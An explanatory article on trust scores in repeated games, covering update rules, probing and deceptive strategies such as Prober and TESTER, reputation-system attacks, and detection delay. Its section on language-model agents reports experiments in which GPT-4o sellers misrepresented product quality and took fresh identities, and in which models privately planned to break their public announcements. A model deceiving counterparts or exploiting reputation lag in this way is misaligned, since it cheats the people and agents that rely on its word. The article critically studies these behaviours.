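# Trust-based reputation systems against deceptive and probing opponents

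## How a trust score is formed and used in repeated interactions

A trust-based reputation system is a procedure for deciding whom to cooperate with when the same parties meet repeatedly or can hear about one another from third parties. An agent using one records how each other party has behaved, reduces that record to a trust score, and cooperates only with parties whose score is high enough. Online marketplaces run such systems for buyers and sellers, and researchers have proposed them for file-sharing networks, where some users pass on viruses. In research on multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs that act independently and affect one another, the reputation system is often part of the software agent itself.

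A trust score is one agent's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a particular opponent will cooperate next time. "Opponent" here means the other party, whether friendly or hostile. Calculating the score takes only a line or two of arithmetic. Most of the difficulty arises because opponents have their own interests and may care what their score is.

### The repeated game

The usual setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version used in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, although they would have got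 3 each by cooperating.

The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma repeats this game between the same two players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry notes that a move can then reward or punish what the other player did earlier. How much that matters depends on how likely another round is. Suppose that after every round there is a chance w of one more, and that the opponent cooperates until it meets a defection and then defects for good. Always cooperating yields 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − w). Always defecting yields 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating yields more whenever w is above 1/2, and at w = 0.9 the totals are 30 and 14. Axelrod calls this influence of later rounds on the present one the shadow of the future.

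Cooperation depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round. Neither will then reward the other in it for cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tit-for-Tat, the simplest entry, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move. According to Tesfatsion's *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (2003), every program played every other program and a copy of itself for 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. Tit-for-Tat also won a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from people who had all seen the results of the first.

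Axelrod concluded that cooperation depends more on the durability of the relationship than on trust, and Tit-for-Tat does not estimate how trustworthy its opponent is. It responds only to the opponent's last move, so it treats a single slip after a hundred cooperative rounds the same as the latest defection by a habitual defector. It also ignores anything other agents may know about the opponent. A trust score is meant to take into account both the opponent's longer history and what other agents know.

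### Trust and reputation

In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang adopts Diego Gambetta's definition of trust as the subjective probability with which one party expects another to perform an action that the first party's welfare depends on. A trust score expresses that probability as a number. Jøsang also reports the economist Oliver Williamson's objection that "trust" adds nothing to the existing economic notions of reliability, utility and risk. The objection matters little here, since a trust score is only an estimate of reliability.

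Reputation is evidence about an opponent that comes from the reports of other agents, called witnesses. Trust and reputation can conflict. Jøsang's example is "I trust you despite your bad reputation", said by someone whose private experience outweighs what others report. But ignoring reputation can also be a mistake. *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems* (Jurca, 2007) opens with an eleventh-century letter from Khalluf ben Musa, a merchant in Palermo, to his partner in Alexandria. Khalluf's goods had gone unsold for years, and he wrote that he would never have entered the partnership if he had listened to what people said.

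How much an agent can rely on its own experience, rather than on reports from others, depends on how often it meets the same partner. According to figures collected in *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003), 89% of buyer-seller pairs on eBay dealt with each other only once over five months, so a buyer there has little except reputation to go on. Two programs in a 200-round match can rely mostly on their own experience. *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, 2026), which tests several kinds of trust-keeping agent, also distinguishes reputation from trust and treats reputation as evidence for trust. Combining reports with experience raises further problems because witnesses can lie. The rules that follow need only the agent's own experience.

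### Two update rules

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a rule that comes straight out of textbook statistics. Count an opponent's cooperations and its interactions so far. Then

score = (cooperations + 1) / (interactions + 2).

The derivation treats the opponent's cooperation rate as an unknown quantity p. Before any evidence, the agent regards every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After r cooperations and s defections, Bayes' rule gives a Beta distribution for p with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The score is the mean of that distribution, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which is the share of cooperations after adding one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection. A stranger therefore scores 0.5. One cooperation raises the score only to 2/3, which seems about the right amount of caution, and seven cooperations with one defection give 8/10. Jøsang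 and Ismail meant the rule for feedback pooled from many raters, which is why its name includes "reputation", but the calculation is the same when every observation is the agent's own.

The other common rule is the exponential moving average, which Babashov and Gini use for the agent that relies on direct experience:

new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × latest outcome.

The outcome is 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, and the update rate a is the weight of the newest outcome. With a = 0.2 and an old score of 0.5, one cooperation gives a new score of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Each later round multiplies an outcome's weight by 1 − a, so at this rate an outcome from ten rounds ago has a weight of about 2%.

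Here is what the rules make of an opponent that cooperates three times, defects twice and then cooperates again, with every score starting at 0.5:

| Round | Opponent's move | Beta rule | Moving average, a = 0.2 | Moving average, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | cooperates | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 3 | cooperates | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 4 | defects | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
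| 5 | defects | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 6 | cooperates | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The Beta rule is also a moving average, but its update rate falls as evidence accumulates. After n earlier interactions, it moves the old score 1/(n + 3) of the way towards the latest outcome, so the first observation has a weight of 1/3, the tenth 1/12 and the hundredth 1/102. The falling rate is sensible if the opponent's habits don't change.

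Jøsang and Ismail proposed a forgetting factor to give older moves less weight. Both counts are multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 before each new observation is added. A factor of 1 keeps every move at full weight, while a factor of 0 keeps only the latest. Any factor below 1 also caps the score, because it limits how large the counts can grow. For an opponent that always cooperates, the cap is about 0.92 with a factor of 0.9 and 2/3 with a factor of 0.

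### From score to action

The simplest way for an agent to act on a score is to set a trust threshold, cooperating if the score is at or above it and defecting otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, an agent using the fast moving average from the table defects after the opponent's first defection, and one using the slower average defects after the second. The Beta score stays above 0.5 after both, and it would take four defections in a row to bring it below.

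The payoffs of a single round can't determine where the threshold should lie, because defecting has the higher expected payoff at every trust score. If the score is T, cooperating brings 3T on average and defecting brings 5T + (1 − T), which is 1 + T more. This difference grows with T, so in a single round the advantage of defecting is largest against the most trusted opponent.

Only later rounds can justify a threshold for cooperating, and a simple model shows how. Suppose the trust score T is the probability that the opponent cooperates until it meets a defection, and that any other opponent always defects. The agent defects permanently after seeing a defection. Against a constant defector, the agent loses 1 point by opening with cooperation. Against the conditional cooperator, it gains (4w − 2)/(1 − w) points over opening with defection, where w is again the chance of another round. At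 w = 0.9 the gain is 16 points, so cooperation is worth trying at any score above 1/17, or about 0.06. At w = 0.6 the gain is 1 point and the threshold rises to 0.5. The model is crude, but it suggests that a long relationship justifies a good deal of initial generosity.

The threshold depends on the situation as well as the opponent. Jøsang separates reliability trust, which is the estimate, from decision trust, which is the willingness to depend on the other party. Someone who refuses to abseil down a worn rope in a fire drill may use the same rope to escape a burning building, even though their opinion of the rope hasn't changed. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World*, argue for the same reason that thresholds should follow each agent's own preferences rather than a universal standard.

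Some designs have no sharp trust cutoff. Babashov and Gini's agents add a bounded trust term to the estimated value of each action and take the action with the higher total. In their payoff table, mutual defection brings −1 instead of the standard 1, which is worse than the 0 an agent gets for cooperating with a defector. Defection is therefore no longer the better reply to every move. In a single round, an agent maximizing its points should cooperate with the opponents it trusts least, those with scores under 1/3, and defect against the rest. This game, known as Chicken, still rewards betraying a cooperator, but its point totals are not directly comparable with those from the standard game.

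### Prediction and deterrence

A trust score should predict what the opponent will do, and it should make betrayal a losing choice for any opponent that can work out how the agent decides. These two purposes correspond to two kinds of uncertainty, which *Reputation feedback and trust in online platforms* illustrates with Airbnb. A host may know that the flat is defective and keep quiet about it, or the quality of the stay may depend on what the host does out of the guest's sight. The guest needs a forecast to deal with hidden defects, while the host needs an incentive to behave well unobserved. Dellarocas (2005), in *Reputation mechanism design in Online trading environments with pure moral hazard*, studies hidden conduct alone, in a setting where everyone already knows the sellers' costs and abilities. Since there is no hidden type to predict, the mechanism is designed only to get sellers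 to make an effort as often as possible. Jurca even treats "signaling" and "sanctioning" mechanisms as separate kinds.

A single trust rule can predict an opponent's behavior accurately but fail to deter defection. Suppose an opponent defects in every tenth round against an agent that uses the Beta rule with a threshold of 0.5. The score settles near 0.9, which matches the opponent's rate of cooperation. Because the score stays above the threshold, the agent goes on cooperating. The opponent averages 3.2 points a round instead of 3, while the agent averages 2.7.

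Tit-for-Tat, by contrast, responds to any defection on the next move but can forecast poorly. It amounts to a moving average with a starting score of 1 and an update rate of 1, so its score is always either 0 or 1. Against an opponent that cooperates at random 80% of the time, its forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.32, twice that of forecasting 0.8 every round.

Axelrod began his project believing that a player should be slow to anger, but his tournaments convinced him that it is better to respond quickly to a defection. He argues that the longer a defection goes unanswered, the more likely the other player is to conclude that defecting works, and the harder the pattern is to break. This seems right for opponents that learn or plan. But retaliation doesn't change the behavior of a program that defects at random, and when two players both use Tit-for-Tat, a single accidental defection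 leads them to take turns retaliating indefinitely.

### What averaging assumes

Simple averaging assumes that the opponent has a fixed cooperation rate, which does not respond to the score, and that each move is an independent draw from it. If so, the order of the moves carries no information, and the Beta rule ignores it. Jøsang and Ismail work through an example of 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the final score is 26/52, the same as a stranger's, and reversing the order of the ratings would not change it.

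A forgetting factor or a moving average relaxes half of the assumption by letting the rate drift over time. Neither allows for an opponent that reacts to the agent's moves, and therefore to the score behind them. This can cause trouble even with a friendly opponent. Suppose an agent uses the Beta rule with a threshold of 0.6 and meets Tit-for-Tat. A stranger's score is 0.5, so the agent opens with a defection. Tit-for-Tat opens with cooperation, which raises the score to 0.67. The agent then cooperates, but Tit-for-Tat defects in response to the agent's first move, and the score falls back to 0.5. In each of the first five rounds, one player cooperates while the other defects. Both defect in the sixth, and neither ever cooperates again. From then on, the score sinks towards 0 and predicts Tit-for-Tat's behaviour more and more accurately, but the agent itself caused that behaviour. With a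 threshold of 0.5, the two would have cooperated in every round.

A hostile opponent can deliberately raise its score by behaving well for as long as necessary. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had already built up good ratings by rating each other and making honest sales.

Deceptive and probing opponents can exploit two faults in a trust score. The score may update too slowly, so that the agent keeps cooperating for many rounds after the opponent starts defecting. It may also be miscalibrated, for example standing at 0.8 for opponents that cooperate half the time, and more rounds may not correct it. Babashov and Gini give both faults as reasons why an agent with a high average payoff can still do badly against these opponents, but they ran no experiment to separate the two.

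## What deceptive and probing opponents do

An agent loses fairly little from a trust score that updates slowly or misestimates the chance of cooperation if its opponents behave the same way whatever it does. It loses more to opponents that test how it responds, or that cooperate now in order to defect later.

A probing opponent defects early or occasionally to learn whether the agent retaliates, then acts on what it learned. If it would have made the same later moves after any response, its defections were not probes. A deceptive opponent behaves so as to make its trust score higher than its later conduct warrants. The evidence for deception is a score that proved too high because of the opponent's own earlier cooperation. Neither definition requires intentions in any rich sense, so a program a few lines long can satisfy both.

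Many harmful opponents are neither deceptive nor probing. A program that always defects is openly hostile, so its score correctly falls towards 0 and the agent soon stops cooperating. A program that cooperates at random half the time has a score that hovers around 0.5, and nothing the agent does changes the program's behavior.

Extortionate opponents are harder to classify. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs by choosing its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. The paper calls such rules zero-determinant strategies. An extortionate one keeps its own surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 at a set multiple of the other player's surplus. For a multiple of 3, one such rule cooperates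 with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Against an agent that always cooperates, it cooperates in 7/11 of rounds and averages 3.73 points to the agent's 1.91. The agent would average only about 1 point by always defecting, so it does better by giving in. This opponent is neither deceptive nor probing, since it applies the same four probabilities throughout and the agent's trust score for it settles near 0.64, which is accurate. If the agent is making a mistake, it is in how it acts on that score.

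### A match against Prober

Prober is a stock program in simulated tournaments. It opens with defect, cooperate, cooperate. If the agent cooperated in rounds 2 and 3, Prober defects for the rest of the match. Otherwise, it plays Tit-for-Tat. Suppose the agent tracks trust with a moving average that starts at 0.7, and its trust threshold is 0.5. The table shows the match at two update rates, with C for cooperation and D for defection. Each score is the one the agent acts on in that round.

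| Round | Score, a = 0.1 | Agent | Prober | Score, a = 0.3 | Agent | Prober |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | C | D | 0.70 | C | D |
| 2 | 0.63 | C | C | 0.49 | D | C |
| 3 | 0.67 | C | C | 0.64 | C | C |
| 4 | 0.70 | C | D | 0.75 | C | C |
| 5 | 0.63 | C | D | 0.83 | C | C |
| 6 | 0.57 | C | D | 0.88 | C | C |
| 7 | 0.51 | C | D | 0.91 | C | C |
| 8 | 0.46 | D | D | 0.94 | C | C |

With an update rate of 0.1, the opening defection lowers the score only to 0.63. The agent cooperates in rounds 2 and 3, so Prober defects from round 4 onwards. Prober exploits the agent in round 1 and in rounds 4 to 7, and both defect from round 8 onwards. With a rate of 0.3, the opening defection lowers the score to just below the threshold. The agent retaliates in round 2, so Prober switches to Tit-for-Tat, and the two cooperate from round 3 onwards.

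With Axelrod's payoffs and a match of 25 rounds, the slower agent gets 24 points and the faster one 74. Prober gets 49 against the slower agent and 74 against the faster one, so exploiting the slower agent doesn't benefit Prober either. Prober would earn more by cooperating after round 3 in any match longer than 11 rounds, but its rule doesn't depend on the match's length.

The faster agent was also a little lucky in its starting score. If it had started at 0.72 instead of 0.70, its score in round 2 would have been 0.504, and it would have cooperated. Prober would then have exploited it in rounds 1, 4 and 5. In that case, a high update rate still limits the loss but no longer deters Prober.

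Prober both probes and deceives the slower agent. It cooperates in rounds 2 and 3, which brings its score back up to 0.70, and then never cooperates again. Prober makes the same two moves against the faster agent, but there the play that follows justifies the rising score. The same opponent can therefore count as deceptive against one agent and not against another.

Two entries in Axelrod's second tournament probed more carefully. TESTER, by David Gladstein, also opens with a defection and then cooperates twice. If the other player ever defects, TESTER cooperates once as an apology and plays Tit-for-Tat from then on. Otherwise it defects in every other round. It could exploit Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, because TESTER never defects twice in a row. It would also do better than Prober against the slower agent above. The cooperative moves between defections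 keep the score up, and the agent first retaliates in round 23, after 11 defections. By then TESTER has 88 points and the agent 33. The faster agent retaliates in round 2, and the two settle into cooperation, as with Prober.

TRANQUILIZER, by Craig Feathers, reverses the order. It cooperates for the first dozen or two dozen moves, provided the other player does too, and then tries a defection. If the other player goes on cooperating, TRANQUILIZER defects more often, but as long as it averages at least 2.25 points a move, it never defects twice in a row or in more than a quarter of moves. Neither agent in the table would respond to this. If TRANQUILIZER defects in every fourth round, the faster agent's score is still about 0.6 immediately after a defection, and TRANQUILIZER averages 3.5 points a round to the agent's 2.25. TRANQUILIZER fits both definitions because it cooperates to build tolerance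 and then measures how much there is.

### Hard cases

Joss, from Axelrod's first tournament, plays Tit-for-Tat except that it defects one time in ten when Tit-for-Tat would cooperate. It isn't deceptive on the definition used here, though Babashov and Gini call it deceptive without defining the word. Against an agent that always cooperates, Joss cooperates about 90% of the time from start to finish, so a score of 0.9 is correct. It isn't probing either, because it defects without provocation at the same rate whether or not the agent has retaliated.

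Babashov and Gini's other example of deception is Soft Grudger. In its usual form, it never defects first and answers a defection with four defections followed by two cooperations, so it is hard to see whom it deceives. The labels matter because a result for "deceptive opponents" depends on which programs the experimenters put in that group.

Handshake cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. If the other player made the same two moves, Handshake cooperates for the rest of the match; otherwise it defects for the rest. The second-round defection tests whether the other player is a copy of Handshake. Retaliation makes Prober cooperate, but against Handshake it only limits losses. Starting from a trust of 0.7, an agent with the lower update rate loses rounds 2 to 5, and one with the higher rate loses rounds 2 and 3. Handshake never cooperates with either agent again.

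Honest opponents that make mistakes are the most awkward case. Suppose the opponent plays Tit-for-Tat but defects by accident in round 1. Against the slower agent, its first three moves are defect, cooperate, cooperate, the same as Prober's. The slower agent keeps cooperating and loses only the 3 points from the accident. The faster agent retaliates in round 2, the opponent copies the retaliation in round 3, and the agent retaliates again in round 4. The trust score then keeps crossing the threshold in both directions for the rest of the match. Over 25 rounds, the slower agent gets 72 points and the faster one gets 60.

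Prober avoids this cycle only because it cooperates in round 3 whatever the agent did in round 2. So the update rate that gained the agent 50 points against Prober loses it 12 against an honest opponent that defects once by mistake. When the agent chooses its move in round 2, it has seen one defection and can't tell which opponent it is facing.

### What deception exploits

Calculating a single trust score for an opponent usually means assuming that it behaves consistently, that all deals matter equally, that it treats everyone alike, that its name always refers to the same party, and that there will be another round. Deceptive opponents can exploit any of these assumptions that are false.

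In the most familiar pattern, an attacker behaves honestly until it has a good reputation and then begins to abuse it. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru call these attackers "traitors" in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*. In the oscillation attack, which the survey also describes, colluders divide into teams. One team behaves well and supports the others' reputations while another cheats, and they swap roles when the cheats' reputations are too low to be useful. A lone opponent can do something similar if it can work out its own score. Against the slower agent from the Prober match, it can defect whenever one more defection would leave the score at 0.5 or above. It then defects in about 45% of rounds indefinitely, and the agent never retaliates. Some opponents also exploit the delay before ratings appear. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*,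 by Such, describes a seller that makes many bad sales before its reputation reflects them.

An opponent can also be honest in small deals and dishonest in large ones, which is value imbalance in Such's terms. Suppose a seller honors 20 sales at $5 each and then takes $1,000 for goods it never sends. The Beta rule gives the seller 21/22, or 0.95, before the last sale and 0.91 after it. By value, the seller has delivered 9% of what it was paid for. The score reflects fairly well how often the seller delivers, but it is the wrong measure here because it ignores the value of each sale.

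People learn with little help to build trust by telling the truth and then lie when it matters most. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) had senders tell receivers about the state of the world in each of twenty periods. One period carried more weight than the rest, and after each period the receiver learned whether the sender had lied. Some senders were machines that always told the truth, and the others were people who gained when the receiver decided wrongly. Many of the people told the truth until the important period and then lied, much more often than the standard equilibrium analysis predicted. The truthful machines made this tactic possible because a sender with an honest record could have been one of them.

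An opponent can also choose its victims. Such calls this discrimination, and the case that matters here is a seller that serves nearly everyone well and a few buyers badly. If it always cheats the same 5 of its 100 regular customers, its reputation is around 0.95, but those five can expect a cooperation rate of 0. Ignat, Dang and Shalin (2019), in *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior*, call this a playbook attack, a term they take from Jøsang and Golbeck (2009), and argue that it is impossible against scores based only on a user's own experience. This is right in the long run, since the victim's own score for the seller will fall, but such scores offer no protection in the first few dealings, when the victim has no experience to use.

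In whitewashing, or re-entry, an opponent cheats until its score is too low, leaves, and returns under a new name. Hoffman and colleagues point out that systems counting only negative feedback are especially vulnerable, because a newcomer then looks as good as someone with years of honest dealing. Any generous starting score creates some of the same problem. With a starting score of 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 and an update rate of 0.1, an opponent can defect four times under each new name before others stop trusting it.

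Finally, an opponent may know when play will end. In a repeated trust game, one player sends money that the other may partly return. Ignat and colleagues cite work showing that cooperation in this game declines towards the end of a session of known length. Online sellers seem to behave similarly. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) as finding that negative feedback for eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave. This is consistent with sellers running down a reputation they no longer need, though some may have left because they were already failing.

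These patterns combine easily, and opponents can strengthen any of them with false reports about themselves or their accusers.

### When it pays to spend a reputation

An opponent that has earned an agent's cooperation can gain by betraying it if the agent responds slowly enough. Let w again be the chance of another round, and suppose that once the opponent starts defecting, the agent goes on cooperating for k rounds and then defects permanently. If the opponent keeps cooperating, its expected total payoff is 3/(1 − w). If it defects from now on, it gets 5 a round for k rounds and 1 a round afterwards, for an expected total of (5 − 4wᵏ)/(1 − w). The opponent therefore does better by defecting whenever wᵏ is below 1/2.

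If the agent responds to betrayal after one round, betrayal pays only when w is below 1/2. If the agent takes four rounds, as the slower agent did after round 3 of the Prober match, betrayal pays whenever w is below about 0.84. At w = 0.9, betrayal pays if it goes unanswered for at least seven rounds.

Large deals have a similar effect. Suppose the agent always responds after one round, but the current deal is worth S times the usual one. The opponent gains 2S by defecting now and loses 2w/(1 − w) in expected later payoffs, so it should defect if S exceeds w/(1 − w). At w = 0.9, it should defect on any deal more than nine times the usual size.

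*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) showed that reputations can matter even when players know which round is the last. Cooperation normally unravels backwards from a known last round. But if each player thinks there is some small chance that the other is committed to Tit-for-Tat, a selfish player has reason to act as though it were. In this model, a rational selfish player builds trust by cooperating for most of a long match and betrays it only near the end.

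Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, also give a reason to expect reputations to fade when play has no end. They studied a long-lived player who may be either an ordinary payoff-maximizer or a type committed to a fixed way of behaving. The other side sees only noisy public signals of what this player does, as when a parcel arrives damaged even though the seller packed it well. They proved that if the player is ordinary, the probability the other side assigns to the committed type eventually falls to zero in every equilibrium.

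The argument is by contradiction. Suppose buyers never find out which type of seller they face. Since signals keep arriving, this can happen only if the ordinary seller ends up behaving almost exactly like the committed type. Buyers then expect good conduct from either type, so one bad signal hardly affects them. The ordinary seller therefore loses little from a bad signal and has a strong incentive to cut corners. Once it does, its signals differ from those of the committed type, and buyers gradually find out which type they face.

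The Beta rule shows the same weakness in a simple form. The longer an opponent's record of cooperation, the less one defection lowers its score. After 100 cooperations and no defections, the score is 0.990, and one defection lowers it only to 0.981.

The theorem requires that every signal be possible whatever the player does, but that the signals still let the other side tell different ways of behaving apart in the long run. It also requires that an ordinary player would want to depart from the committed behavior once the other side had responded to it. The result doesn't hold if the other side sees every move exactly, because a single departure then gives the player away and a reputation can last. A reputation can also last if the player's type may change, for instance because a business could change hands without buyers knowing. The theorem doesn't establish how quickly a reputation fades,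 and a patient player may profit from it for a long time first.

So the result applies more to online markets than to the matches above, where the agent sees every move and the number of rounds is limited. Even in markets, it supports only the modest conclusion that a good record is weaker evidence about a strategic opponent than about a mechanical one.

### Language-model agents

Researchers programmed the behavior of Prober and TESTER. Recent experiments test whether agents built on large language models behave similarly without instructions to deceive.

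Lei and colleagues built a simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. All of them ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A high-quality product costs the seller $4, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The price depends on the advertised quality, so a seller that passes off a low-quality product as high-quality makes $6 instead of $4, and the buyer loses $4. Buyers see a seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, but learn a product's true quality only after buying it.

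In every round, each seller also answered interview questions outside the market and didn't remember them afterwards. Each question offered one exploiting answer and one honest or cautious answer. The table gives the average share of exploiting answers over five runs in the market where ratings were the only protection.

| Weakness | Exploiting answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Switch to low quality if this were the final round | 100% |
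| Re-entry | Take a new identity to clear many bad reviews | 63.4% |
| Initial window | Sell low quality while buyers have no history to see | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to gain a high rating fast | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Act dishonestly before bad ratings appear | 16.2% |

The first row records answers to a hypothetical question. In every round, sellers were asked to imagine that the round was the last and that their reputation would then be deleted. Their answers therefore don't show that every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, as Lei and colleagues concluded. The question about value imbalance concerned price cuts, which honest businesses make routinely and which sellers in this market could not make. Only in the question about lag was the exploiting option described as dishonest, and the fewest sellers chose it. These differences in wording may explain some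 of the differences between rows.

Sellers behaved much less deceptively than one would expect from the 100% figure. They passed off low quality as high in 26.2% of the units they listed, and took a new identity 10.6 times per run. In the runs that tracked quality round by round, they misdescribed 45.8 of 357 units, about 13%. Sellers could see which round was the last, and all said they would switch to low quality in it. If they had, that round would have had no high-quality products, but the average number of high-quality products on sale was at least 13 in every round.

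The payoffs make this restraint more surprising. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. Lei and colleagues show that a seller interested only in profit would have deceived on every unit from the first round. The instructions didn't tell sellers to deceive, but they gave profit as the sole objective and allowed sellers to advertise any quality they liked. They also said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. Deceptions fell from 45.8 per run to fewer than 10 when the experimenters added messages about rising fees, a price war or unpaid debts, but those runs also let sellers communicate with one another, so the cause is unclear.

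Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, separately told each of nine models that it had publicly announced a certain move in a one-shot game and that the other players had announced theirs. They then asked for the model's actual move. Across six games with three to five players, the models departed from their announced moves in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

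The headline figure includes some fairly innocent behavior. In one game, everyone suffers unless somebody volunteers, and a player who backs out when others have volunteered gains a dollar and harms nobody. The models took such harmless gains 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when a profitable departure would have hurt the group. More importantly, the experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make. Each game also lasted a single round, which left no trust to build up or lose. The experiment therefore provides some evidence of how much weight models give to an announcement, but little about deception as defined above.

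*When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, gives better evidence of planned deception than the market interviews do, because the experimenters could compare each plan with the move that followed it. Three models played six games for ten rounds, and in each round a model recorded a private plan, made a public announcement and then moved. When models departed from their announcements, they had usually already planned to in private. This was true in more than 90% of cases in the conditions with the most deception, and in more than 96% for GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick in two of the games.

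The same model ranged from complete honesty in one game to almost constant deception in another, so a single honesty rate for each model would mean little. In groups of different models, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting payoff gaps of up to 5 points appeared at the start and lasted all ten rounds. Evidently the losing models did not learn to discount the announcements enough to close the gap, though ten rounds may have been too few.

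## Slow trust updates and how opponents exploit the delay

A trust score can lag behind an opponent's conduct because the update rule gives too much weight to old moves, or because information about recent moves arrives late. Raising the update rate reduces the weight on old moves but doesn't make the information arrive sooner.

Sirur's *The Reputation Lag Attack* (2022), a summary of a doctoral thesis, distinguishes two kinds of lag. Propagation lag is the time reports take to travel from one agent to another. Evaluation lag is the time an agent needs to judge its own dealings, for example to discover that a downloaded program contains a hidden virus. Sellers exploit evaluation lag when they delay delivery to postpone bad ratings.

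### Detection delay

Detection delay is the number of interactions between a change in an opponent's behavior and the trust score crossing the threshold. In the simplest case, an opponent that has always cooperated switches to always defecting against an agent with a threshold of 0.5.

Under the Beta rule, an opponent that cooperates n times and then defects d times has a score of (n + 1)/(n + d + 2), which falls below 1/2 only when d is greater than n. An opponent that has cooperated 20 times can therefore defect 21 times before the agent stops trusting it, and one that has cooperated 100 times can defect 101 times.

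Under a moving average, each defection multiplies the score by 1 − a, where a is the update rate. A score that starts at 1 is (1 − a)ᵈ after d defections. With a = 0.1, the score is 0.53 after six defections and 0.48 after seven, so the delay is seven defections. With a = 0.3, it is 0.49 after two, so the delay is two defections. Once the score is close to 1, further cooperation gives the opponent no extra time.

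A forgetting factor also limits the delay under the Beta rule, however long the record is. With a threshold of 0.5, the Beta score is below it exactly when the discounted count of defections exceeds that of cooperations. A moving average that starts at 0.5 crosses the threshold at the same moment if its update rate is 1 minus the forgetting factor. A factor of 0.9 therefore limits the delay to 7 defections.

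These delays determine when betrayal is worthwhile. By the earlier calculation, betraying an agent that takes k rounds to respond is worthwhile whenever wᵏ is below 1/2, where w is the chance of another round. Against a moving average with a rate of 0.3, this means betrayal is worthwhile only if w is below about 0.71. The threshold rises to about 0.91 with a rate of 0.1, and to about 0.993 under the Beta rule after 100 cooperations. Ignoring rounding, a moving average that starts at 1 deters this kind of betrayal if its update rate is higher than the chance that any given round is the last.

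Evaluation lag adds directly to the delay. If the agent learns each outcome five rounds late, an update rate of 0.3 gives a delay of 7 rounds instead of 2, which is the same delay a rate of 0.1 gives without the lag. Even an update rate of 1 would leave a delay of 6 rounds.

Small changes in behavior also take longer to detect. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulates members of a chip supply chain that behave well for 500,000 transactions and then turn malicious. Their defect probability is then only 0.0015 or 0.002, so even at the higher rate a defect appears about once in 500 transactions. The reputation system eventually identifies these members, and does so sooner when the penalty for each defect is larger. No rule could identify them within a handful of transactions, though, because most of their transactions contain no evidence of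 the change.

### The price of a fast rule

A fast rule also reacts quickly to accidents. Suppose an honest opponent has a 5% chance of defecting by mistake in each round, regardless of earlier rounds or what the agent does, and otherwise cooperates. The table shows how often an agent that starts the opponent at a score of 1 and uses a threshold of 0.5 wrongly stops trusting it at least once in 100 rounds.

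| Update rate | Detection delay | Chance of wrongly dropping the honest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 4 | about 1% |
| 0.3 | 2 | about 22% |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 96% |

With a rate of 0.3, two mistakes in a row are enough to bring a score of 1 below the threshold, and there is a 21% chance of that somewhere in 100 rounds. A few looser clusters, such as three mistakes in five rounds, account for the rest of the risk. With a rate of 0.1, at least seven mistakes have to fall close together. Raising the rate from 0.3 to 0.5 makes these accidental drops much more likely without shortening the delay, since two defections are still needed.

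The Beta rule makes nearly all its mistakes about honest opponents at the start. An honest opponent that errs in the first round scores 1/3 and immediately loses the agent's trust. The chance that its defections ever outnumber its cooperations is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, of which 5 percentage points come from the first round. Once it has 20 more cooperations than defections, the chance is (1/19)²¹, effectively zero. The same lead lets a traitor defect 21 times in a row before the agent stops trusting it.

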